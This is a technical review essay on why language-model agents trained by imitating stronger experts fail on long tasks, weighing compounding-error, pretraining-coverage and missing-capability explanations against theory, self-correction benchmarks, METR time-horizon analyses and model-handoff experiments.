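*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) makes a related argument about command-line agents. It counts two policies as different only if they behave differently on some history within the length used for training, so training on longer histories can increase the number of policies to choose between but can't reduce it. For a fixed network, that number can't exceed $|\Pi|$.

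Walker2d may also be too easy to reveal compounding. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, trained students on 25 expert runs of each of seven standard control tasks. On Walker2d, plain behaviour cloning scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496, and on nearly all the tasks it came within the expert's margin of error. They concluded that such benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding seen in real systems.

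### A small student and a large expert

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes by whether the student can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert visits the states the student will reach. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the student's error rate in states the expert visits, and $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the student visits a state to how often the expert does.

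| Regime | Student can represent the expert | Expert visits the student's states | Extra cost of behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | falls to zero with enough data |
| Goldilocks | no | at least $1/C$ as often | at most the smaller of $TCu\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$ |
| Hard | no | some of them never | up to $T^2\varepsilon$ |

On a 50-step task with a 1% error rate and repairs that take three steps, behaviour cloning loses at most 7.5 steps per run if the student visits no state more than five times as often as the expert ($C = 5$). The bound is 25 steps in the Hard regime, and 1.5 if the student learns from the expert's answers in its own states to the same error rate. In the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues can also remove the factor $C$ without querying the expert again, by running the student in a simulator and giving more weight to the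 expert examples that resemble the states it reaches.

The theorem of Foster and colleagues applies in the Easy regime. A model that imitates its own predecessor, as Reflection's Beam does, may also be in that regime, but a 4-billion-parameter student copying a much larger expert almost certainly isn't.

Taken literally, the definition puts most small text agents in the Hard regime. If each turn the student writes is on average twice as likely under the student as under the expert, a 30-turn history is about a billion times as likely, which would make $C$ too large to be useful. But many of these histories differ only in wording and call for the same next action, so the ratio could be far smaller if it were computed over kinds of history rather than exact histories.

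A student that can't represent its expert has another problem, which more data does not fix. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the best student in the class is at squared Hellinger distance $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, next-token prediction can select one at a squared distance of order $\varepsilon^2 T$, up to a fixed maximum. The paper gives distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as a case where this may arise.

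An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in one run out of 1,000 the expert works in a style that student A can't reproduce, and that each action in such a run adds 20 to A's log loss. A copies the expert perfectly in all other runs, so its average loss is 0.02 per step. Student B gives the expert's action 99% probability at every step of every run, for an average loss of 0.01. SFT therefore favors B, even though A departs from the expert in only 0.1% of runs and B departs in 63% of 100-step runs and 87% of 200-step runs.

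In this example a good student exists, but minimizing the loss leads to a worse one, and the damage grows with the horizon. So the dependence on horizon that Foster and colleagues removed comes back when the student is too small. It also matters again whether the horizon is counted in turns or tokens, because a run of 100 turns may contain tens of thousands of tokens.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that a different loss that compares the probabilities of whole traces would avoid the problem in principle, but it is impractical to compute. They also prove that any method that adds up separate losses for each step can do worse than the best student by a factor proportional to $T$. This result covers some methods that query the expert online, so training on the student's own states does not automatically solve the problem. However, the proof uses a class of students that misses the expert only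 by an amount that shrinks exponentially with $T$, so it is uncertain how much the result matters in practice.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) finds that small students benefit more clearly from querying the expert. An expert may have strong habits about which of several equally good edits to make. A student must learn those habits to copy the expert, but to match the expert's success rate it only needs to learn which edits work. Viano and colleagues give an algorithm that learns this by querying the expert along the student's own runs, and they prove that learning from recorded traces alone can't generally do the same.

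In experiments on small control tasks, the algorithm's advantage was largest when the student's network was much narrower than the expert's. It also beat DAgger, which still copies the expert's actions. Part of the gain from training on a student's own runs may therefore come from changing what the student has to learn, which could help even if errors did not compound.

### Imperfect training and imperfect experts

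Real training also stops before it finds the best policy in the class. Foster and colleagues show that if the student's total log loss per trace is within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the best achievable, its shortfall grows by an amount proportional to $R\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, with no factor of $T$. But $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ covers the whole trace, so a gap of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.1 over 100 steps. A developer who trains every student to the same loss per token should therefore still expect worse results on longer tasks.

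On Walker2d, the log loss on unseen expert traces predicted the student's reward well. Caccia and colleagues found the opposite for their web agent, but that agent was imitating much larger models, so it did not meet the theorem's conditions.

Language-model experts usually sample their actions, which makes them stochastic. On pass-or-fail tasks the guarantee still doesn't depend on the horizon, but the shortfall shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many traces instead of 10 times as many. If every step earns a reward, the number of traces needed can again grow with the square of the horizon, and Foster and colleagues prove that querying the expert doesn't avoid this in the worst case.

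An expert whose actions vary can be hard to imitate even in very short tasks. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step problem in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, while the right second action is easy to learn. A student working from traces has to reproduce the pattern, but one that can query the expert can take any first action and learn what to do next. Similarly, *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows that when a question has several correct answers, maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated ones can fail even in a single step, where no drift is possible.

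Experts also make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) model an expert who acts at random with probability $\eta$ at each step. The student should match what the expert would achieve without these slips. The number of traces needed can then grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. With 5% slips and 100 steps, this factor is about 190, and only 0.6% of traces contain no slip. If the student can query the expert, the number grows only polynomially with $T$.

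The researchers tested this on a task of adding 31 numbers modulo 7. Without noise in the expert's traces, models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) learned fastest. With 20% noise, models trained with SFT or standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, while those trained with two methods based on the theory reached perfect accuracy. This noise was harsh, however, because the researchers corrupted everything the expert wrote after its first mistake. Expert agents, by contrast, often notice and repair their mistakes, and filtering by tests removes many of the runs in which they don't.

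Their second task was school mathematics, with a teacher of 1 billion parameters and a student of 270 million. All the methods that trained on the student's own text beat SFT, even when the teacher sampled normally, as the argument about small students would predict. However, those methods also used the teacher's probabilities for each token, while SFT used only sampled text, so the states in the training data were not the only difference.

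Training on the student's text has its own problems over long horizons. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, study a student that learns from several teachers, one of which is its own initial version. They show that the usual on-policy objective can favour a wrong opening to a long answer even when it ranks complete answers in the same order as the expert.

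### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that imitation need not compound errors just because agents act over many steps and influence their own inputs. If the student can represent a deterministic expert, SFT on enough whole traces ensures that it rarely departs from the expert's actions, and more steps do not require more traces unless the task becomes more complex. The theorem also rules out a general guarantee that DAgger will need fewer traces than SFT.

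It is still unclear whether small students drift and whether queries would help them. If they do drift, their limited capacity is part of the cause, so drift and missing capability overlap as explanations more than the dispute suggests. A useful experiment would be to train students of several sizes on the same expert traces, including one as large as the expert, and compare them on tasks that differ in length but require the same skills. If the gap to the expert widened with length only for the smaller students, length would matter mainly because they can't represent the expert. If it widened just as much for the largest student, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps too few traces or training that stopped too early.

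## The argument that pretraining already covers off-expert states

The guarantees for behaviour cloning assume that the student learns only from the expert traces. That is true of a robot policy that starts from random weights, but a language-model student has already been pretrained on bug reports, terminal logs, code reviews and forum threads in which somebody tries a fix, watches it fail and tries another. A state that appears in no expert trace may therefore still resemble a lot of text from pretraining.

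In the date example, an expert would rarely edit the wrong copy of the file. But plenty of programmers have made that kind of mistake, and some have written about it and what they did next. On this view, expert traces only need to show the student what kind of task it is doing, because pretraining on accounts like these has already taught it how to recover when something goes wrong. Covariate shift would still occur, but it would do little harm.

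### Who holds this view

The argument extends the broader superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) quotes their claim that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training". On this view, fine-tuning mostly selects a format. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) applies it to reasoning and says that fine-tuning on a few examples "teaches the model to format its existing reasoning ability".

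For agents, the most striking support comes from *LIMI* (2025), which reports that a model trained on only 78 curated traces scored 73.5% on AgencyBench. The best of four well-known models in the comparison scored 45.1%. Seventy-eight traces can't contain many kinds of mistake, so if the resulting agent recovers well from mistakes, it must have learned most of that ability elsewhere. However, an overall score doesn't measure how often the agent recovers.

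A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* suggests that language models stay grammatical over very long texts because "the internet contains enough small grammar deviations followed by correct text". The commenter expects the most trouble where people do their thinking in private, as with scientific papers, which present the finished argument without the wrong turns. By this reasoning, pretraining should cover software repair well, since bug trackers record many wrong turns, but it probably covers office work inside a company's private software poorly.

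*Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) disputes the view that pretraining already supplies the necessary skills. It claims that "general-purpose foundation models lack agentic inductive biases", so fine-tuning has to teach new skills and the desired behaviour at the same time. It proposes an extra stage of pretraining aimed at agents. The midtraining results of Singhal and colleagues also suggest that ordinary pretraining leaves some skills untaught. Expert traces accounted for most of the gain that lasted through SFT, which would be odd if the model had already learned the same skills in pretraining.

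### Self-recovery in text generation

Researchers had a version of this dispute before language-model agents existed. They used the term "exposure bias" for the problem that a model trained to continue human text must continue its own text in use. Many of them believed that errors would therefore build up along the text. He, Zhang and colleagues tested this belief in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), titled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* in its 2021 version.

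Researchers trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 words of an article it had not seen. The next 20 to 60 words came from either the real article or the model. The model then wrote 20 more words, and the researchers compared the quality of those words in the two cases. If errors build up, the model should write much better after real text than after its own, and the gap should grow with the length of the passage.

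Neither happened. Real text improved the continuation by about 1% or less on automatic measures. Human raters preferred the continuations of real text by about 1% for quality and 3% for consistency with the preceding text, and the gap did not clearly grow with length.

The researchers also shuffled the words in the real passages. This time, unshuffled passages led to scores 6% to 10% higher on one standard measure, but the effect faded as the model kept writing. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it was cancelling out whatever harm exposure bias did.

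The study is good evidence that text models do not degenerate into gibberish, but it is much weaker evidence about agents, because an open-ended article has no right answer. In one printed sample, the model continues the biography of an Australian air force officer by making him chief flying instructor at "Moth City" and having him fly Japanese Zero fighters after the war. The sentences are fluent, so the sample looks fine by the study's standards. He et al. acknowledge that a model that entirely ignored the preceding text would pass their test. A text model can also recover by moving on to something new, but an agent can't escape a wrong edit this way, because the edit stays in the codebase until somebody reverts it.

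The dispute came back with larger models. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that if each token has a chance $e$ of taking the text off course, a text of $n$ tokens stays on course with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, replies that the algebra is right but the formula assumes no error is ever repaired. Miranda proposes using experiments to test whether this formula or a model that allows recovery from errors fits better.

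This alternative is easy to work out. Suppose an agent that is on track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and an agent that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $r$. The chance that it is on track after $t$ steps is

$$\frac{r}{r+e} + \frac{e}{r+e}\,(1-r-e)^t.$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the results after 100 steps are as follows.

| Chance of recovery per step | Runs on track after 100 steps |
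|---|---|
| 0% | 36.6% |
| 1% | 56.6% |
| 5% | 83.4% |
| 20% | 95.2% |

If the chance of recovery, $r$, is only 20%, the share on track still levels off at about 95%, however long the task is. The pretraining argument amounts to a claim that $r$ is well above zero in off-expert states. The formula favors this claim by assuming that every mistake can be undone and that the chance of recovery doesn't fall as the agent keeps failing.

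### Seen, possible and reliable

People who say that pretraining "covers" off-expert states may mean any of three things:

1. Pretraining contained states like this one.
2. In this state, the student gives the right action some probability.
3. It gives the right action enough probability that a user can rely on it.

Each claim is stronger than the one above it, and people often use evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one. For software agents, pretraining almost certainly contained similar states. There is also good evidence that the model usually gives the right action some probability. The claim that it takes the right action reliably is harder to support.

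The company Essential AI looked for recovery skills in models that had not been fine-tuned. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) examines 40 checkpoints of the OLMo-2 models, saved at different points in pretraining, on six sets of problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. Each problem came with a chain of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, usually followed by the word "Wait". When another model had written the flawed reasoning, the checkpoint corrected the error in at least one problem in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set. The checkpoint did so in 154 combinations when the reasoning came from its own earlier attempt.

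Requiring "at least one" correction is a very weak test, because some of the sets built from a model's own mistakes held several hundred problems. At one point the paper describes the 154 combinations as 64.2% of "task attempts", which makes recovery sound far more common than the count shows. The finding supports only the claim that recovery has some probability after pretraining alone.

When models were given flawed reasoning from another source, their accuracy rose steadily with pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of compute. When the mistakes were their own, the correlation ranged from 0.09 on general knowledge to 0.69 on one of the coding sets. In all six sets, compute correlated more strongly with how often models pointed out an error in their own reasoning than with how often they fixed it. This gap is partly a result of the test's design,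 because Essential AI kept only problems that every checkpoint of a given size had failed, and a model that lacks the knowledge to solve a problem won't solve it by noticing an error.

In a small test on tool use in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), a model corrected 27.2% of failed tool calls on its next action before RL and 41.4% afterwards. So the model could clearly produce the right action before RL, but it usually did something else.

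### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give the difference between possible and reliable a precise form. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ in the data, and $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ its probability under the trained model. Their coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

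The coverage profile is the share of responses in the data to which the model assigns a probability at least $N$ times too low, so a lower share is better. It determines how often drawing about $N$ responses from the model and keeping the best one will fail. For an agent, $x$ can stand for a state and $y$ for the actions that follow.

Training minimises the average log loss, which can be low even when a model covers rare states very poorly. Suppose 1% of the states in the training text call for a recovery, and each state has one right action. One model is perfect everywhere else but gives the right action a probability of one in a million in the recovery states. Its average loss is $0.01 \times \ln(10^6)$, or about 0.14. A second model gives the right action a probability of 87% in every state and has about the same average loss. If recoveries make up 30% of states once the agent is acting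 by itself, the first model errs in nearly all of them, or about 30% of the time overall, while the second still errs only 13% of the time.

The average is even less useful for long responses. Chen and colleagues show that the best general guarantee based on it requires roughly $N = \exp(D/\varepsilon)$ attempts to bring the failure rate down to $\varepsilon$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the data and the model over the whole response. A gap of only 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over a 200-token response, so guaranteeing a failure rate of 10% would take about $e^{20}$ attempts, or 485 million.

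The same paper contains the best theoretical support for the pretraining argument. Models trained by next-token prediction tend to have much better coverage than this guarantee suggests. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can improve faster than the average loss and need not worsen with length. In their graph-reasoning experiments, the divergence grew in proportion to response length while coverage stayed the same. Coverage could also get worse late in training even as the average loss kept improving.

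These results require the data to contain good responses with reasonable probability, because a model that imitates its data can't cover what is missing from it. Coverage is also defined as an average over prompts from $\mu$, the training distribution. An agent's off-expert states follow a different distribution, so good average coverage on pretraining text doesn't guarantee good coverage in those states, which is what the pretraining argument needs.

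Coverage is also a much weaker requirement than reliability. Suppose the student assigns a successful repair 5% probability in some state. A developer who can sample 50 attempts and test each one will find a success 92% of the time, but a user who lets the agent act once will see it fail 95% of the time. RL and systems that try many patches can make use of a 5% chance, while an agent working alone on somebody's files usually can't.

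### Why the likely continuation may be the wrong one

The main reply to the pretraining argument is that although the student saw plenty of failures in pretraining, the text after a mistake often contained more mistakes, because the same person wrote both. A model that predicts text well should therefore predict further mistakes once it has seen one.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 80% of authors are careful and 20% careless. At each step a careful author makes a visible error 1% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. After an error, a careful author repairs it at the next step with probability 90%, and a careless one with probability 30%. A reader who knows all this sees a single error in the first step. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the author is careful is now

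$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = 16.7\%.$$

After one error, the probability that the author is someone who would almost certainly repair it falls from 80%, the share of such authors overall, to 16.7%. The predicted chance of an error at the next step rises from 4.8% to 16.8%, and the predicted chance of a repair is only 40%.

| What the history shows | Chance the author is careful | Chance the next step repairs the error |
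|---|---|---|
| One error in the first step | 16.7% | 40.0% |
| The same error, left alone for one more step | 2.8% | 31.7% |
| 20 clean steps, then one error | 93.4% | 86.0% |

A predictor like this has seen errors and repairs, and it gives the repair a substantial probability. It still fails to repair the error most of the time, and a repair becomes less likely once it has left the error alone. In the last row, though, a long clean history protects against a single slip. The effect should therefore hurt weak students most, since their histories already contain clumsy steps before they make a serious error.

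Experiments on long tasks have measured this tendency, called self-conditioning, although language models are not exact Bayesian reasoners and the numbers here are made up. The effect may be stronger than in this example because of how text is edited before publication. Careful authors delete most of their mistakes before anyone else reads the page, so the mistakes left in published text come disproportionately from careless authors.

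Razied, a commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, makes the same reply with the example of a chatbot that writes that a queen has been captured when it hasn't, and then "conditions its future output on its mistake being correct". *LLMs are trained to assume their output is perfect*, another forum post, attributes this to training, in which the text before each prediction is always correct. The post suggests, as speculation, that this is why Claude got stuck when it wrote false notes to itself while playing *Pokémon*. "Correct" is too strong for pretraining, where the earlier text is whatever somebody wrote, mistakes included, but it fits SFT on filtered expert traces much better.

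*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models respond differently to their own mistakes than to a user's. It placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply and compared how often the model still reached the right answer. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as the proportion by which success falls when the error is in the model's own text. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. At that rate, a model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message would recover from only about 21% of the same errors in its own reply.

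The two-author example predicts this difference, because a mistake in the user's message is evidence about the user, while a mistake in the reply is evidence about whoever is writing the reply. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which is also consistent with the example, since careless authors seldom stop to reconsider. But every item in the test contains an error, so a model that always revised its answer would also score well. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) addresses the open question of how generating a piece of text suppresses the detection of errors in it.

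Tsui planted these errors, and many of them were easy to spot. When shown errors that models had made naturally, presented as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They probably didn't know how to fix some of the rest, which would be a lack of capability rather than a failure to use what they know. Agents also have an advantage over a model answering a single question, because much of the evidence that something has gone wrong comes from outside. In the date example, the crash report comes from the environment, and only the mistaken diagnosis is in the student's own words.

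### Does fine-tuning preserve recovery skills?

Even if pretraining teaches the student to recover from errors, people use it only after SFT. The two-author example suggests that SFT could strengthen or weaken that ability, depending on what the traces contain.

Training on expert traces should make the model expect a careful author. If the share of careful authors it expects rises from 80% to 99% and nothing else changes, the chance of a repair after one early error rises from 40% to about 80%. But if the traces are so clean that the model also learns that careful authors make a visible error only once in 10,000 steps, an error becomes almost proof of a careless author, and the chance of a repair falls to about 33%, below the 40% before SFT. Traces in which the expert slips and recovers avoid this problem because they show careful authors making mistakes.

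Tsui found few such recoveries in ordinary fine-tuning data, after counting words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However". The median example in widely used instruction datasets contained none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets, and its blind spot fell by 76.0% on average. On a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 97.1% to 34.7%. Fewer than 2% of the training examples were about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of checking itself rather than more mathematics.

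This is good evidence that the right traces can bring out recovery skills. It is weaker evidence that SFT had removed them, because the Llama model had already been fine-tuned when the experiment began. To show that SFT erodes these skills, an experiment would have to start from a purely pretrained model and plant the same errors before and after SFT on flawless traces. The web agent of Caccia and colleagues may be an example of such erosion. After enough training on successful runs, it stopped writing out its reasoning, which is where an agent would write "Wait" and correct itself.

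Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *RS-Claw-Evolution* that small agents that analyse satellite images overfit badly when they train only on error-free traces, and then break down when a real tool fails. To fix this, they collect runs that contain failures and recoveries, and keep the failed turns in the history but leave them out of the loss, so that the agent learns what to do after a mistake without learning to make it.

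In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured recovery before and after SFT in agents that operate a desktop computer. They took failed runs, found the action that caused each failure, and cut the run off between 0 and 25 steps later. An agent then took over without being told that anything was wrong. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model detected the inherited error in 19.9% of cases before SFT, and in 35.2% after SFT on 8,577 traces that start from a failure and end in a verified recovery.

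The way the researchers made the training traces supports part of the pretraining argument. Wherever possible, they took the recovery from the same Qwen model they later trained, giving it hints about the earlier error and removing those hints before training. In those cases, the model could already complete the task once somebody pointed out the mistake, but it lacked the tendency to notice it unprompted. Training also raised its success on a set of ordinary desktop tasks, given three attempts each, from 9.2% to 24.5%, so it had become a better agent in general, not only better at recovery.

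The errors were hard to notice partly because they often gave no immediate sign. Most were wrong decisions, such as reading records from the wrong year, and 78.1% of them became apparent only three or more steps later, with a median delay of 17 steps. Pretraining may well have taught a model how to respond to an error message, but that doesn't help it before a message appears.

A model can also be good at a task but poor at noticing its own errors. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the ordinary desktop tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. The 18.5% understates how often it recovers in general, because Hu and colleagues drew their test cases only from failed runs and so excluded mistakes that Kimi-K3 fixed in runs that succeeded.

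## The view that agents lack the needed capability

Suppose the student in the date example makes no wrong turn. It opens the current file, reproduces the crash and reads the error message, just as the expert did. The right fix has to distinguish an empty date from a missing one, because other parts of the library depend on the difference. The student doesn't see this and writes a patch that returns nothing in both cases, so the patch fails. Every state in this run could have come from an expert trace. The student lacked the ability to write the right fix, and would have failed at that step even when continuing from the expert's own history.

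On this view, students do worse than their experts because they are weaker models, and the unfamiliar states they end up in are mostly a symptom of that weakness.

### Long tasks fail without drift

A student can fail most long tasks even if every step is within its reach. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions as LeCun's argument about long texts: each step independently goes right with probability $p$, and no error is ever repaired. In this constant-error model, an agent completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$, and the length it completes with probability $s$ is

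$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 69-step task in half of its attempts, and one that is right 99.9% of the time completes a 693-step task equally often. For success in four out of five attempts, the lengths drop to 22 and 223 steps. At high accuracies, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete at a given success rate.

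A small difference in error rate per turn therefore has a large effect on the share of tasks solved. Ahmad and colleagues' student solved 61.7% of its repair tasks, and the better of the two experts solved 80.2%. If every run took 60 turns and this model held, the student would err on 0.80% of turns and the expert on 0.37%. That difference is too small to notice by reading a few turns, and it involves no drift.

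Sinha and colleagues also tested how long models can keep up a very easy task. They gave each model a dictionary of words and numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns, and smaller models failed sooner. A short test can therefore hide a difference in ability that matters a lot over a long run. But the constant-error model fits these results badly, because it implies an error rate of about 4.5% at every step, while the models made almost no errors at first and more as the runs went on.

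### Is the failure rate constant?

Most of the evidence on real tasks comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human, which would give each agent a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough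 given the noise. Human success rates fell much more slowly with task length. People completed about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict 0.4% (the paper's figure of 6.25% is an arithmetic error). Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes.

By February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had given up the hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data,

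$$S(t) = \exp\{-(t/c)^{\kappa}\},$$

where $c$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ says how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if $\kappa = 1$, falls during a task if $\kappa$ is lower and rises if it is higher. The estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. At 0.6, the failure rate drops by about 24% each time the elapsed time doubles. That would be bad news for the drift view as well, since compounding errors should make the rate rise.

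The inference doesn't hold because METR observes each task at only one length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of 0.5% per minute on easy tasks and 5% per minute on hard ones, and that half the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. The average failure rate starts at 2.75% per minute, but after an hour the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, and the average rate on the tasks it hasn't yet failed is 0.78% per minute. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

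Zhao learns more by using repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant within a task, succeeding in both of two attempts should be as likely as succeeding once on a task twice as long. If the rate rises within a task, the equivalent single task should be less than twice as long. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the comparison suggested a rising rate. In the newer data, the signs of a rise among the strongest models disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed.

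A rising failure rate would fit compounding errors. It would also fit tasks becoming harder for the agent faster than they become longer for humans, so that a four-hour task contains harder steps than a one-hour task. Zhao acknowledges that METR's data can't distinguish the two explanations. The method also assumes that repeated runs of the same task are independent, and that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. Most of these agents were also trained with RL, so their failure rates are only indirect evidence about imitation.

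Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that better supports the capability view. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated attempts at a METR task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. An agent that makes errors at random should solve a task on some attempts and fail it on others. Failing the same tasks every time suggests that the agent lacks a capability they require, although an agent that takes the same wrong step every time would produce the same pattern.

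### Starting from the expert's states

A more direct test is to put a weaker model into a stronger model's run and see whether it still fails. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Handoff Tax*, using SWE-bench Verified and two pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. The handover came between the 5th and 50th percentile of the stronger model's usual run length. When the weaker model inherited the full history, it was not told about the handover. In one variation, it inherited only the edited files and a note that a previous agent had worked on the task.

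| Tasks solved | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Weaker model finishes, with files only | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Weaker model finishes, with files and history | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Stronger model alone | 75.8% | 85.8% |

With the full history, the weaker Claude model closed half of the gap and the weaker GPT model closed 79%. The rest of the Claude gap remained even though the run began in the stronger model's states, but it doesn't measure missing capability exactly, because the weaker model could still drift after taking over.

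*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B solved 29.2% of them alone. When it took over from Kimi K3 after the first 30% of a run, it solved 69.9%, close to Kimi K3's own 73.5%. When it took over from GLM-5.3 at the same point, it solved 61.1%, which equals GLM-5.3's own score.

The constant-error model predicts much lower numbers. If each model's errors were spread evenly over a run, Kimi K3 and Qwen together would succeed with probability $0.735^{0.3} \times 0.292^{0.7}$, or 38.5%. The weaker model's errors must therefore be concentrated near the start. Perhaps the hardest decisions come early and the stronger model makes them, which would fit the capability view. Or perhaps a good start keeps the weaker model in states where it makes fewer mistakes, which would fit the drift view.

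One of the paper's case studies clearly supports the capability explanation. The task was to fit peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of scattered light. When Qwen took over at the 30% mark of a run by GPT-5.6 Sol, it fitted the peaks in the wrong coordinate system and failed. By the 45% mark, GPT-5.6 Sol had worked out how to convert the horizontal axis, and Qwen succeeded when it took over there. So Qwen failed from a state that the stronger model had reached, and succeeded only after that model had supplied the missing idea. But the researchers looked for cases in which an earlier handover failed and the next one worked. They also had only one run from each point, so some of those differences are probably luck.

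*VH-GPO* (2026), an RL method, includes a search that could account for luck. A teacher takes over partway through a student's run and completes the task. The method then returns control to the student after different numbers of teacher actions, picks the earliest point from which the student succeeds, and confirms that point with fresh attempts. Researchers could apply the same search to whole expert runs. If a student kept failing from every point before a particular expert action and succeeded after it, that would be good evidence that the action was beyond the student's ability.

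Ganz and colleagues paired off-the-shelf models, as did *AgentBaton*, and none of these models had been trained specifically on its partner's traces. A student fine-tuned on the expert's traces would have training data more similar to the expert's history, so it might do better after a handover than these models did.

### How failed runs end

Two of the studies that trained students on repair tasks also used a language model to assign one main cause to each failed run. Lauffer and colleagues used GPT-5 on the runs of their 32-billion-parameter student. Li and colleagues, who adapted DAgger to language-model agents, used Claude Opus 4.7 on those of their 4-billion-parameter student. The first table covers runs whose final patch failed the tests. "Corrected" traces are those the student began and the expert finished.

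| Student and training | Wrong solution | Wrong file | Syntax or runtime error | Instructions not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, expert traces | 59.7% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 22.8% |
| 32B, expert and corrected traces | 59.8% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 24.2% |
| 4B, before training | 74.3% | 21.1% | 6.6% | not a category |
| 4B, SFT | 55.8% | 23.8% | 20.3% | not a category |
| 4B, DAgger | 64.4% | 19.7% | 15.9% | not a category |

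Across the main training methods in both studies, wrong solutions made up 50% to 72% of these failures. The share was highest after RL, which barely changed the 4-billion-parameter student's behaviour. Runs that ended without a patch showed a different pattern.

| Student and training | Stuck in a loop | Context full | Tool errors | Budget used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, expert traces | 50.0% | 16.1% | 33.9% | not a category |
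| 32B, expert and corrected traces | 53.7% | 18.5% | 27.8% | not a category |
| 4B, before training | 16.0% | 29.4% | 3.8% | 49.2% |
| 4B, SFT | 30.5% | 55.1% | 1.1% | 13.9% |
| 4B, DAgger | 22.7% | 57.5% | 0.0% | 19.3% |

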